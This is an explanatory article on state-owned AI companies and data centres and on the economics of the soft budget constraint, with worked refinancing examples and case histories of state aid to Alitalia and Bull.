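# State-owned AI and the soft budget constraint

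## What state-owned AI is and what a soft budget constraint is

State-owned AI consists of the AI companies, models and data centres that governments own. An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its losses and behaves accordingly. Economists developed the idea to explain the state firms of socialist Hungary and have since applied it to banks, hospitals and local governments. It matters for AI because computing is expensive and chips age fast, so a publicly owned AI company or computing centre can easily spend more than it earns. A minister, a state bank or a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) then has to decide whether to provide more money. Managers who were fairly sure of getting that money will have run the organisation differently from the start.

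Large private firms can also have a soft budget constraint, because they can count on rescue, and public ownership does not always lead to one.

### Forms of public ownership

The simplest form of state-owned AI is a company the state sets up to sell AI. The best-known example is Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025.

Elsewhere, a telecoms company that the state already controlled has moved into AI. China Mobile has about a billion mobile customers, and its state-owned parent group held 68.67% of its shares on 30 June 2026, according to China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026). On that date China Mobile had 112.7 exaflops of AI computing capacity, part of it rented (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). That is about 5% of the national total of 2,185 exaflops at the end of June, reported in Xinhua's *China's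 intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). China Mobile's capacity includes 12 regional AI computing centres and several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026).

China Mobile made a profit of 78.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Its phone business could cover any losses in its computing business for years without a subsidy appearing in the state's budget, because the money would come from inside the company. Its "intelligent computing" services brought in 5.3 billion yuan in the half-year, up 130%, but that figure is revenue and doesn't show what the services cost to provide.

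A public research supercomputer has almost no sales. A government funds it with money granted in advance, so the equivalent of a loss is a cost that exceeds the grant. One example is El Capitan, at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It was the largest known public AI machine in May 2025, according to *GPU Clusters*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

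Governments also buy shares in private companies. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to give the US government a stake worth $8.9 billion. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that the stake is passive, meaning the government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters. By 24 April 2026 the shares were worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Intel is not a state-owned enterprise, since the government does not control it, but a government that holds shares in a company has a financial reason to keep it alive.

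Many policy writers use a wider term, "public AI". *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) applies it to any government effort to develop chips, cloud computing, models or applications. Much of what the paper describes involves no state-owned company. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, for instance, gives researchers computing time and model access that private firms have mostly donated. In New York's Empire AI, the state pays while scientists at partner universities guide the technical decisions. The paper uses the term "state-corporate fusion" only for countries such as China, where the government is present in the market through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. Soft budgets are the greatest concern there, although a private contractor also has a soft budget if a ministry keeps adding money to its contract.

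### How much AI computing the public sector owns

The public sector owns a small and falling share of AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI systems and their owners. In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the dataset, and companies owned less than 40%. By March 2025 companies owned about 80% and the public sector about 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year over that period, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest known private cluster, xAI's Colossus.

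The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share may well be higher. But the classification can also overstate the private share. Pilz and colleagues count a system as private if its owner is a company, and as mixed if a private project got more than a quarter of its funding from a government. They have no separate class for state-owned companies, so the 15% covers government bodies and universities but leaves out the owners for which the soft budget constraint matters most.

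No newer count fills that gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% is a rough ceiling on what states and their companies could own. The real figure must be a good deal lower, because the 29% also includes xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and private buyers in China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made around 15% of its AI sales in 2025 to "sovereign AI" projects, its term for purchases that governments outside the United States support or facilitate. That share doesn't measure state ownership, because companies appear to own most of these projects, as Epoch AI notes.

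All the computing capacity that China Mobile runs or rents comes to a little over half of what Colossus alone had in March 2025.

### Kornai's Hungarian firms

The idea of the soft budget constraint comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai. In 1968 Hungary's government stopped setting compulsory output targets for its state firms and told managers to seek profit instead. On paper, the firms now faced much the same discipline as companies in a market economy. But Kornai, who watched them through the 1970s, noticed that firms that lost money year after year did not close. Officials gave them subsidies, tax concessions, cheap loans or better prices, and managers knew they would. Kornai and Ágnes Matits later examined the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that taxes and subsidies had levelled profits so much that a firm's profit before the state stepped in was a poor guide to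 its profit afterwards.

Kornai borrowed the term "budget constraint" from the textbook theory of the household, which cannot spend more than its income and savings allow. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), his fullest account of the idea, he treated the constraint as a fact about behaviour that can hold strictly, loosely or hardly at all. A firm with a soft budget pays less attention to prices, since a bad purchase will not bankrupt it. It asks for more materials and investment than it can use well. Its managers learn that lobbying the ministry can help the firm more than cutting costs. Kornai argued that this excess demand for inputs across the whole economy was a main cause of the chronic shortages in socialist countries.

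### The 2003 definition

By the 1990s economists were using the phrase for many kinds of bailout, and Kornai joined Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland to define it in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003). Their definition covers any organisation with its own budget, such as a firm, hospital, university or town. The budget constraint is hard if the organisation must shrink or close when its losses persist. The constraint can soften when a supporting organisation, such as a ministry, state bank or parent company, is ready to cover some or all of the losses. But the constraint is soft only if the organisation expects to be rescued and behaves differently as a result.

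An invented example shows why the expectation matters so much. A state computing centre is considering buying chips for $300 million. There is a 40% chance that customers turn up and the chips bring in $500 million, and a 60% chance that they bring in only $100 million. Average revenue is 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 100 = $260 million, so the purchase loses $40 million on average and a manager with a hard budget turns it down.

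Now let the manager believe that, if the customers stay away, the state will cover the $200 million shortfall with probability *q*. The centre's expected gain becomes

0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 200 × (1 − *q*) = −40 + 120*q*,

which is positive as soon as *q* exceeds one third. The chips are as bad a purchase as before, and the manager buys them anyway. Complete confidence in a rescue is not necessary for this, and the state may not have paid out a cent so far.

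By the same arithmetic, a single unexpected rescue does not count as a soft budget constraint. If the manager put *q* at zero when making the decision, the rescue cannot have distorted it. The rescue does damage later, when this manager and others who read about it raise their *q*.

### Why supporting organisations pay, and how

Kornai, Maskin and Roland list several motives for rescue, some of them respectable. The supporting organisation may already have money in the project and judge that a further payment is the best way to recover some of it, which is the logic of the standard formal model of refinancing. The state may be paternalistic and feel responsible for a firm it owns and for the people who work there. Politicians may fear losing votes over job losses in their constituencies. Officials who approved a project may keep funding it to delay a bankruptcy that would expose their mistake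 and damage their reputations. Other rescues are meant to stop one failure from dragging down suppliers, lenders or customers, and some are simply corrupt.

Rescuing a company to prevent spillovers, or making a further payment to recover past investment, can be the right decision at the time. The problem is that other managers can anticipate such help. Many governments also back public AI projects for national security and self-sufficiency, motives that matter little in the Hungarian case. A government that believes it must have a domestic model will find it hard to threaten the only company that makes one with closure.

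The support that softens a firm's budget constraint can be fiscal, credit or indirect. Fiscal support comes from the state's budget and includes subsidies, new equity, and taxes that officials reduce, postpone or fail to collect. Credit support includes loans below the market rate, the rollover of loans that the borrower cannot repay, and suppliers who tolerate unpaid bills. Indirect support, such as a tariff on competitors, a rule that excludes them or a guaranteed order, does not visibly move public money to the firm. If a ministry requires every public office to use a national AI model that it would not otherwise have chosen, it is paying for the model's losses through the offices' budgets.

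### Signs to look for

Researchers cannot directly observe how soft a budget constraint is, so they look for indirect evidence. Four signs are standard, and these are the tests for any state-owned AI organisation.

- Subsidies, measured against losses. They are the easiest to find in public accounts, but they miss soft loans and captive customers, and they mix rescues with payments for services that the state really wanted.
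- Arrears, meaning taxes, loans or electricity bills that stay unpaid for long periods. A creditor who could force payment and does not is giving support, whatever the books call it.
- The survival of loss-makers. Where firms with many years of losses almost never close, somebody is keeping them open. This sign is weaker for AI than for steel, because private investors also fund young technology companies through years of losses. What matters is whether the funder could walk away and sometimes does.
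- Expected rescue. This comes closest to the definition and is the hardest to measure. One method is to ask: James Anderson, Georges Korsun and Peter Murrell (2000) surveyed managers in Mongolia after its mass privatisation about whether they could count on state aid. Another is to look at the terms on which outsiders lend.

China Mobile has the same credit ratings as the Chinese state, A+ from Standard & Poor's and A1 from Moody's. Those ratings would satisfy lenders who believed that Beijing stood behind the company, but also lenders who had looked only at its profits, so they are limited evidence of state backing. Ratings would be more informative for a state-owned company that was losing money and could still borrow as cheaply as its government.

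### Losses that the state means to pay for

A public AI organisation can lose money every year and still have a hard budget. Governments own such organisations for reasons other than profit. According to Sitaraman and Parek's summary, proponents of public AI want to fund public goods that companies neglect, add competition to a concentrated industry, depend less on foreign technology firms, and spread the economic benefits more widely. The last aim also motivates discussion of government stakes in private companies. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, connected the idea to political pressure over whether Americans should share in the industry's profits.

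A loss by itself is little evidence of a soft budget constraint. Suppose a public computing centre costs $100 million a year and earns $40 million from companies, and the government has agreed to pay the other $60 million so that universities can use it free of charge. The government is then buying computing time for universities. If costs reach $120 million and the centre has to cut staff or machine time, its budget is hard. If the government covers the extra $20 million, and the managers had planned on it, the budget is soft because the $60 million didn't really limit their spending.

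Public aims can be interpreted so broadly that an official can nearly always justify a loss afterwards as the cost of security or regional development, and sometimes the official will be right. New York placed Empire AI's computing centre at the university in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful, which also spreads the benefits of AI beyond New York City. China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme puts data centres in the thinly populated west partly for the same reason. Whether such a choice is sound policy or a favour to a region depends on its cost and on whether anybody set a limit on that cost before construction started.

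## Why an owner pays a second time

A government can set a spending limit before construction starts, then find with the building half finished that keeping to the limit would lose more money than breaking it. Economists call this a commitment problem, the inability to keep a promise once breaking it costs less. Most early explanations of rescues were political and focused on governments' fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that rescues can happen without political motives. The owner in their model cares only about money and calculates correctly, but still pays a second time for projects it would have rejected had it known what the manager knew.

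### Fast and slow projects

Maskin's *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (1996) gives a simpler version of the model. Every project needs one unit of money per period. A fast project takes one period and returns more than one unit, so it is worth funding. A slow project takes two periods and returns less than the two units it needs. The manager knows from the start which kind a project is, but the owner finds out only after paying the first unit.

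Managers invest none of their own money. Their reward is whatever the owner cannot take from them, such as a large staff, a reputation for building things, or money they divert from the project. Maskin assumes that this private gain is positive if the project is finished and negative if the owner abandons it. A manager with a slow project will therefore apply for funding only if a second payment seems likely.

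Suppose that the owner has paid one unit and learns that the project is slow. If it stops, it gets nothing back and has lost 1. If it pays again, the finished project will be worth *R* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. The owner can raise *p* by supervising the manager, at a cost ψ(*p*) that climbs more and more steeply. It supervises up to the level *p\** at which a little more supervision would cost as much as it added to expected revenue. Over both periods the owner then ends up with *p\*R* − ψ(*p\**) − 2, and it makes the second payment if

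*p\*R* − ψ(*p\**) − 2 > −1.

A slow project is a bad investment if the left-hand side is below zero. If the left-hand side is between −1 and 0, the owner regrets starting the project but still finishes it.

The first unit is gone whether the owner stops or continues, so it cancels out, and the condition for continuing becomes *p\*R* − ψ(*p\**) > 1, meaning that the second unit returns more than one unit. The owner is right to ignore the money it has already spent, so this is not the familiar error of throwing good money after bad. But managers can predict that the owner will ignore it, so they bring it slow projects. Berglof and Roland (1998) compared several models of soft budgets in bank lending and found in all of them that refinancing is the best choice for whoever decides at the time, so the threat to close the project is not credible.

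### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a ministry funds AI data centres. A slow centre needs two payments of $1 billion each. Once finished, it is worth $2 billion if it attracts enough customers and nothing otherwise. Without supervision, it has no chance of attracting enough. The ministry can choose among three levels of supervision.

| Supervision | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value less supervision |
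|---|---|---|---|
| Close | $100 million | 70% | $1.3 billion |
| Moderate | $40 million | 60% | $1.16 billion |
| Light | $5 million | 50% | $0.995 billion |

Close supervision pays best, so *p\** is 0.7. The centre loses $0.7 billion in total (0.7 × 2 − 0.1 − 2 = −0.7), so the ministry would never knowingly approve it. But stopping after the first payment would lose $1 billion, so the ministry pays again.

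If ten managers apply, six with fast centres that earn $0.3 billion each and four with slow ones, the ministry funds them all because it can't tell them apart. The fast centres earn $1.8 billion, the slow ones lose $2.8 billion, and the programme loses $1.0 billion overall. If managers had believed that the ministry would refuse a second payment, the four with slow centres would not have applied and the programme would have earned $1.8 billion.

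Announcing a refusal is not enough, because the managers know that carrying it out would increase the programme's loss. With the four slow centres already under way, the loss would rise from $1.0 billion to $2.2 billion. A ministry that knows it will give in should run the programme only if fewer than 30% of applicants are slow, since the programme breaks even at that share. At 40%, the ministry does better to fund nothing, but the country then loses the six good centres.

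The ministry could try to build a reputation for refusing second payments. Refusing all four managers would cost it an extra $1.2 billion once, but would save $2.8 billion in every similar programme afterwards if it convinced later applicants that they would be refused too. Maskin concedes that the models assume that reputation fails without explaining why. One plausible reason is that the minister who takes the $1.2 billion loss may well have left office before the savings arrive.

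The ministry could also pay a small fee to any manager who admitted, before the money was spent, that a project was slow. The fee would be much less than a loss of $0.7 billion, but Dewatripont and Maskin argue that it would attract people with hopeless projects, who would apply just to collect it.

### Splitting the money between two lenders

If a single owner with plenty of money can't refuse to pay again, one remedy is to make sure whoever pays first has no money left for a second payment. Suppose Bank A lends the first $1 billion and has no more to lend. When the centre turns out to be slow, the manager has to borrow the second billion from Bank B, which can't see how closely Bank A has been supervising.

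Bank B lends only if it expects to get its $1 billion back. If it believes the centre has a 70% chance of success, it must receive $1.43 billion (1/0.7) of the $2 billion when the centre succeeds. That leaves $0.57 billion for Bank A, which still bears the whole cost of supervision. Bank A would now earn $300 million on average from close supervision and $303 million from moderate supervision, so it chooses moderate supervision. Bank B can work this out as well. At a 60% chance of success, it needs $1.67 billion, which cuts Bank A's share to $0.33 billion and makes light supervision Bank A's best choice. At a 50% chance, Bank B needs the entire $2 billion. Bank A would then get nothing and have no reason to supervise, so the centre would have no chance of success and Bank B does not lend.

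Managers with slow centres expect this and don't apply. Because the two banks supervise less well than the ministry would have, they end up with a better set of projects.

Splitting the finance makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a successful centre were worth $2.8 billion, Bank B's $1.43 billion would leave Bank A with $1.37 billion, enough to keep it supervising closely. The second loan would go through, and the banks would complete a centre that loses $0.14 billion over its life.

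Dewatripont and Maskin call it "fairly heroic (or foolhardy)" to represent a credit market by two banks. They then model a market in which many small investors can pool their money into banks of any size. When a small bank's supervision is too weak to make refinancing worthwhile, small banks drive out large ones, because large banks attract the slow projects and lose money on them.

Whether a lender can pay a second time depends on how much money it can still get, which may have little to do with its total size. Spending its whole budget in the first round would not necessarily stop a ministry from paying again. In the example, it would put $10 billion into ten centres at once, but the six fast centres would soon pay back $7.8 billion, more than enough to finish the four slow ones. A national government is the extreme case, since it can also tax, borrow and print money.

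Other models reach a similar result in different ways. When several lenders must agree to change a contract, agreement gets harder as their number grows. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) describes a model by Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu in which two investors have different private information about the best way to continue a stalled project. Each would gain by misreporting it, so they may have no good way to choose a plan and may prefer to close the project.

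### Jobs and shared control

An owner that cares about more than profit is even more willing to pay a second time. If the value of a successful centre falls to $1.5 billion, finishing a slow one loses $1.05 billion (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.1 − 2) and stopping loses $1 billion, so an owner interested only in money closes it. A government that also values the jobs at a completed centre at $0.1 billion counts the loss from finishing as only $0.95 billion, so it pays.

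Even after counting the value of the jobs, the government regrets this rescue because it would rather have kept the whole $0.95 billion. The same holds if the jobs are worth anywhere between $0.05 billion and $1.05 billion. Above $1.05 billion, the government would have wanted the centre from the start, knowing that it was slow, and the loss would be the price of the jobs. Maskin and Xu argue more generally that adding employment to the owner's aims strengthens the incentive to refinance. In their account, politics works through an earlier investment, whereas Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny model a bargain in which a politician pays a firm to employ more people than profit would justify.

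David Li (1992) found another reason for a publicly owned project to continue when stopping would be more profitable. In Maskin's account of the argument, a private lender decides alone whether to pay again, while under public ownership the state and the enterprise decide together, and the project continues if either of them wants it to. In the example of the $1.5 billion centre, assume that closing it would save the state $50 million, and that its manager would gain $30 million from completion and lose $30 million from abandonment. The manager would agree to closure only for at least $60 million, which is more than the state would save, so the state makes the second payment. In general, the project continues when the manager's stake in completion exceeds what closure would save.

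Li's result depends on who can block a closure, and whether a firm is state-owned is only a rough guide to that. His definition counts a private joint venture as public if each partner can insist on continuing a project, and a state firm as private if its board can close one without anyone else's consent. At a state AI centre, the party able to block closure may be a regional government or a partner university, which could easily have more at stake in the project's survival than any manager.

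### What the chips would sell for

Dewatripont and Maskin assume that an abandoned project is worth nothing. This assumption fits a half-dug tunnel better than a data centre, where much of the money goes on chips that other buyers want. A simple extension of their model, not in the paper, gives the unfinished project a resale value.

Suppose the ministry in the earlier example, whose centre is worth $2 billion if it succeeds, could sell the chips for $0.5 billion if it stopped the project. Stopping now would lose $0.5 billion and finishing would lose $0.7 billion, so the ministry would close the centre. Managers with slow projects would expect this and stay away. The ministry does better by closing the centre whenever the chips would sell for more than $0.3 billion, which is the amount by which the return on the second payment would exceed its cost.

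This gives AI hardware a modest advantage over most public works, but a ministry can lose it. It may spend the first billion on land, cooling and a grid connection and buy chips only with the second, so it has little to sell when it decides whether to finish. It may also take too long to decide. If a year of review cuts the resale value of the chips from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion, finishing becomes the cheaper choice again, and the delay has caused the rescue. Politics can also outweigh the resale value. A government that puts a value of $0.25 billion on the jobs at a finished centre will pay to finish it even when it could sell the chips for $0.5 billion.

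### Better uses for the money

So far the owner has chosen only between finishing a slow project and stopping it, but the same billion could also fund a new one. Berglof and Roland (1997) added this option to the model by letting a bank divide its funds between new loans and troubled old borrowers. The option to fund new projects hardens the budget constraint when those projects are good on average and vary in quality. If they are poor, the bank keeps refinancing old projects, which crowds out new ones.

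In the data-centre example, spending a second billion on a slow centre brings back $1.3 billion, a gain of $0.3 billion. Suppose the ministry has only $1 billion left and ten new applicants like the original ten. A new centre picked at random loses $0.1 billion on average, so the ministry is better off finishing the slow one. If every new applicant could gain $0.6 billion, the ministry would drop the slow centre and fund one of them, even if it were no stricter than before.

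A shortage of good projects therefore sustains itself. The ministry keeps rescuing slow projects because the alternatives look poor, and they look poor partly because managers with slow projects expect rescue and keep applying. Berglof and Roland suggest that banks can escape this cycle by screening and monitoring firms, which makes new lending more profitable relative to old. They find that large banks may be tougher than small ones because screening is expensive, the opposite of what Dewatripont and Maskin concluded. The two results rest on different assumptions about how a large bank uses its size, so neither justifies a general rule that public funders should be small.

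The argument also holds only if funds are limited. A finance ministry that can borrow another billion will finish the slow centre and fund the new one too. Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, whose model Maskin and Xu describe, modelled a central government that hands its budget to local governments competing for investment. Each local government wants to spend on infrastructure to attract outside capital, so it gives up more by bailing out a failing firm and refuses more often. But the competition also pushes local governments to build more infrastructure than the country as a whole needs.

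Some owners expect to be rescued too. When a ministry funds a data centre through a state bank, the bank may keep a bad project going even if it can afford to close it. Maskin and Xu describe an earlier paper by Berglof and Roland in which a bank with enough bad loans does better by continuing to refinance them and asking the government to cover the cost.

### Competition, conglomerates and national champions

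Maskin and Xu trace the problem to the financial system itself, in which a single organisation holds all the money and can't promise to withhold it. They conclude that no reform will cure the soft budget constraint while that system remains, not even competition among state-owned firms in the product market. They think this is one reason why reforms such as Hungary's disappointed. Two state data-centre companies can compete hard for customers while both depend on the same treasury, and when one of them has a slow centre, the treasury still loses $0.7 billion by rescuing it and $1 billion by closing it. Competition might lower the value of a finished centre until closing it made sense, as it did at $1.5 billion, but then a modest concern for jobs was enough to make the treasury choose rescue again.

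Maskin and Xu also apply this reasoning when the single source of money is a private firm, because people can renegotiate a budget more easily inside one company than between separate companies in a market. A technology group that pays for a slow data centre out of its advertising profits faces the same choice as the ministry, and its managers can predict the decision just as well. China Mobile is exposed in both ways, because the state controls it and its phone profits could cover the second payment. A private group is more limited than a government, though, because it can't levy taxes and its lenders may stop lending.

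The evidence from Mongolia fits the emphasis on deep pockets. In the survey described earlier, a quarter of the enterprises expected state aid if they got into difficulty, and central government owned a large proportion of those (Anderson, Korsun and Murrell, *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?*). Central government has more money than a town or a private owner. But the firms it kept may also have been larger or more important, so the survey doesn't show that the owner's money was the cause.

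Lin and Lee (2003), in *Policy Burden, Moral Hazard and Soft Budget Constraint*, attribute soft budgets to policy burdens, the costly tasks that a state imposes on a firm, and not to public ownership itself. In their model, a policy burden always leads to a soft budget when competition is strong enough, presumably because a firm in a competitive market has no spare profit to cover the burden. A private firm with the same burden is even more prone to a soft budget than a state firm and demands larger subsidies. If they are right, selling a national AI company while still obliging it to serve unprofitable regions would make its soft budget problem worse.

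Competition does help with a different kind of soft budget constraint, which Ilya Segal modelled and Maskin summarises. Suppose a country has only one maker of a national AI model. The company can modernise at no cost and earn $0.1 billion a year, or fail to modernise and lose $0.2 billion. If keeping the model running has a public benefit of $0.8 billion, the government will pay up to that much to prevent closure. If the company can bargain for half of that, it has $0.2 billion left after covering its loss. That is twice what it would have earned by modernising, so it has a reason not to modernise.

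When there are many possible makers, a company that neglects to modernise has only a small chance of being the one that receives the subsidy, so the sure profit from modernising is worth more to it. The drawback is that the country then has more companies than it needs, each paying to train its own model.

### When finishing is the right decision

A hard budget can also prevent good projects. Dewatripont and Maskin add a very profitable long project that takes two periods and looks exactly like a slow one after the first. Suppose each of the six good managers can choose between a fast centre that earns $0.3 billion and a long project that costs $2 billion and returns $3 billion. If no one will make a second payment, all six choose fast centres and the programme earns $1.8 billion, as before. An owner known to pay twice gets six long projects and four slow ones, and has to supervise all ten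 closely because it can't tell which are which. The long projects earn $0.9 billion each after supervision and the slow ones lose $0.7 billion each, so the soft budget earns $2.6 billion in total, more than the hard one. If the long projects returned only $2.8 billion, the soft budget would earn $1.4 billion, less than the hard one.

Lenders' expectations can be self-fulfilling. If lenders assume that any project asking for more money is a bad one, good managers avoid long projects, and only bad projects ask for more. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why American and British companies seemed more short-sighted than German and Japanese ones, whose banks stayed with them for longer. A state that wants its own frontier AI developer may be looking for a funder that will pay twice. If so, it should budget for some slow projects, because a funder willing to refinance long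 projects will end up refinancing some slow ones too.

Refusing to pay again is also pointless when it deters nobody. The model assumes that managers know their projects are slow. If a centre is late because a power company missed its connection date, and the manager could not have foreseen this, closing the centre gives future applicants no useful warning. The owner should then ask only whether the second billion will bring back more than a billion. In research, often neither side knows at the start how long a project will take, and Qian and Xu later included this assumption in a model of their own.

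The threat of closure does not deter managers who gain even from failure. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that if an abandoned project still leaves its manager better off, both good and bad managers apply for funding however the finance is arranged. This applies to someone who gets a better job for having launched a national AI centre, whatever became of it. Splitting the funding would not keep such a person away, so the owner would have to change what managers stand to gain.

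An owner may let a losing project run on purpose. In a model by Chong-en Bai and Yijiang Wang, which Maskin and Xu describe, the state relies on an agent to screen projects and can't observe how hard the agent works. The best contract requires the agent to complete a few projects that both sides expect to lose money, because this punishes an agent who screened carelessly more than one who took care. The soft budget constraint in this model is part of the contract and doesn't come from a broken promise.

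The owner in Dewatripont and Maskin's model would like to refuse to pay again but can't. Robinson and Torvik, in *A Political Economy Theory of the Soft Budget Constraint*, doubt that politicians want to refuse. A politician's promise to support a business after an election is normally hard to believe. A half-finished project makes the promise believable, because everyone can see that paying to finish it will be worth the politician's while, and the people who run the project then have a reason to vote for that politician. A government that benefits in this way would not split the funding or keep the chips easy to sell, even if both were free.

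## Rescues of state firms in Europe and China

In the refinancing model the owner pays twice, but Italy supported its national airline, Alitalia, seven times in 22 years. European rescues are fairly easy to follow because the European Commission must approve most state aid to companies and publishes its reasons, with dates, amounts and repayment terms. Chinese rescues are mostly bank loans, so the evidence on them consists of estimates and a few large failures.

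### Alitalia

The first four payments below come from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 November 2008* (2008), and the last three come from its *Commission Decision (EU) 2023/2160* (2023).

| Date | Support | Terms | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,750 billion lire of capital (about €1.4 billion) | Commission approved it as state aid, subject to undertakings | Commission cleared the third instalment in 2002 |
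| 2002 | €1.4 billion of new capital | Commission ruled that it was not state aid | Airline needed urgent help by 2004 |
| 2004 | State guarantee for a €400 million loan | Commission approved it as rescue aid | Losses of €626 million in 2006 and €495 million in 2007 |
| April 2008 | €300 million loan | Repayment by the end of the year | Government let the airline count the loan as capital |
| May 2017 | €600 million loan | Repayment by November 2017 | Government extended the deadline several times |
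| October 2017 | €300 million loan | Repayment by December 2018 | Government stopped charging interest in 2019 |
| December 2019 | €400 million loan | Repayment in six months | Government extended the deadline three times, to December 2021 |

The money usually came with a plan to fix the airline. After the 2004 rescue, the trade journal Aviation Strategy wrote that weak managers had sometimes failed to carry out these plans, but that more often the plans had been too mild from the start.

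The government approved the 2008 loan to Alitalia on 22 April, the day Air France-KLM withdrew its offer for the airline. On 27 May it let Alitalia treat the money as capital, which meant the state would be repaid after every other creditor if the airline went into liquidation. None of the private shareholders contributed. British Airways complained that Alitalia was meanwhile adding flights to Los Angeles and cutting fares. British Airways was a competitor and had reasons to complain, but if its account is accurate, a firm close to insolvency was expanding on public money, as a manager with a soft budget would.

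The Commission ruled the loan illegal. Private investors took control of the airline in 2008, and it went on losing money every year. By 2017 the state held only a small indirect stake. Early that year the owners planned to raise €2 billion, including €900 million of new money, if staff accepted cuts, including an average 33% off their pay. The staff voted against the plan on 24 April, the owners withheld the money, and on 2 May the state lent €600 million. Some staff may have voted no because the state had stepped in so often before, though others may have refused to work for a third less.

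The terms of the new loan were unrealistic too. The airline's administrators forecast that it would need €671 million in its first six months, more than the loan provided. Repayment was due in six months, but selling a company in this kind of insolvency took two to three years on average. The Commission concluded that a second loan was foreseeable when Italy made the first. In November 2019 the minister in charge said that Alitalia "will not fail, I feel I can guarantee it". The next month the government lent another €400 million to the airline, which was losing about €2 million a day.

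Alitalia showed all four signs of a soft budget constraint. Public money covered its losses, the state let its own loans to the airline fall into arrears, the airline survived two decades of trouble, and a minister publicly promised a rescue. Its losses over those two decades exceeded €11 billion, according to C4Defence.

Italy stopped rescuing Alitalia and replaced it with a new state-owned airline, ITA, which it set up in 2020. In September 2021 the European Commission ruled that Alitalia had to repay the €900 million it had borrowed in 2017 but that ITA did not. In *Statement by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the Commission decisions*, the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, justified the ruling on ITA by pointing to the break between the two companies. ITA would fly fewer than half of Alitalia's aircraft, drop a number of loss-making routes, and hire far fewer people,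 on new contracts. The Commission also cleared €1.35 billion of state capital for ITA because it found that a private investor could have expected an adequate return.

ITA found a private buyer in Lufthansa, which agreed in 2023 to put €325 million into the airline for a 41% stake (Lufthansa Group, 2023). Lufthansa is now buying another 49% from the state, also for €325 million, and expects to complete the purchase in early 2027, according to Lufthansa Group's *Lufthansa exercises option to acquire a majority stake in ITA Airways* (2026). If Italy paid in the full €1.35 billion, this second sale will return about a quarter of it, and the state will have 10% of the shares left to sell. Italy has a working airline, but it's hard to see how the investment could earn what the Commission expected.

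### Bull

The French computer maker Bull has moved between public and private ownership several times, and the state has funded it under both. In 1966 France launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a computer industry independent of American suppliers. The company at its centre merged with Bull in the mid-1970s, and the government nationalised the merged firm in 1982.

Bull had already received a disputed aid package worth £964 million, according to The Independent, when the French state advanced it FF2.5 billion in February 1993. That December the government and France Télécom, the state telephone company, decided to invest a further FF8.6 billion. The two sums came to FF11.1 billion, or about €1.7 billion. In January 1994 the European Commission ordered France to suspend payment because France had not waited for approval. Its *Commission Decision of 12 October 1994* (1994) approved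 the whole amount with conditions.

The government promised the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it would recapitalise Bull "one last time" and then privatise it. Karel van Miert, the competition commissioner, also promised that there would be no further award.

France privatised Bull, but in 2001 and 2002 it lent the company €450 million. When the European Commission asked about the first €100 million, which it had heard of from other sources, France replied that Bull already had the money. Bull was due to repay the whole loan by June 2003 but did not.

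European rules allowed a company restructuring aid only once in ten years. France therefore arranged to give Bull €517 million at the very end of 2004, when the ten years were up. Bull first had to repay its old debt of €450 million plus interest, but the new payment in effect cancelled that debt, in what vLex's *Information Technology* called a "virtual transaction". In return, Bull owed the state 23.5% of its pre-tax profits for eight years, according to Agence Europe's *In-depth inquiry into new restructuring aid for Bull* (2004).

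Bull's unpaid state loan and long record of subsidies are both signs of a soft budget, but the evidence that its managers expected a rescue is weaker than at Alitalia. No minister guaranteed Bull's survival, and after 1994 the managers had two public promises that no more money would come. Those who remembered the earlier packages had some reason to doubt the promises, and more money did come, but that doesn't establish that anybody at Bull spent more freely in the late 1990s because they expected it.

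The rescue of Bull affected expectations in other countries. When Italy defended its 2008 loan to Alitalia, it cited the Commission's approval of the 2004 payment to Bull as a reason for making an exception to the rule against repeated aid. The Commission did not accept the argument.

Bull recovered enough for the French IT group Atos to buy it in 2014. Atos's debts later forced it to sell assets, and the French state bought Bull on 31 March 2026 for up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on later results, according to Atos (2026). The state is now the sole shareholder of a company with about 3,000 staff and revenue of €720 million in 2025, as reported in The Brussels Times' *French Government completes buyout of Atos' strategic operations*. Bull makes supercomputers and AI servers, including machines for France's nuclear deterrent.

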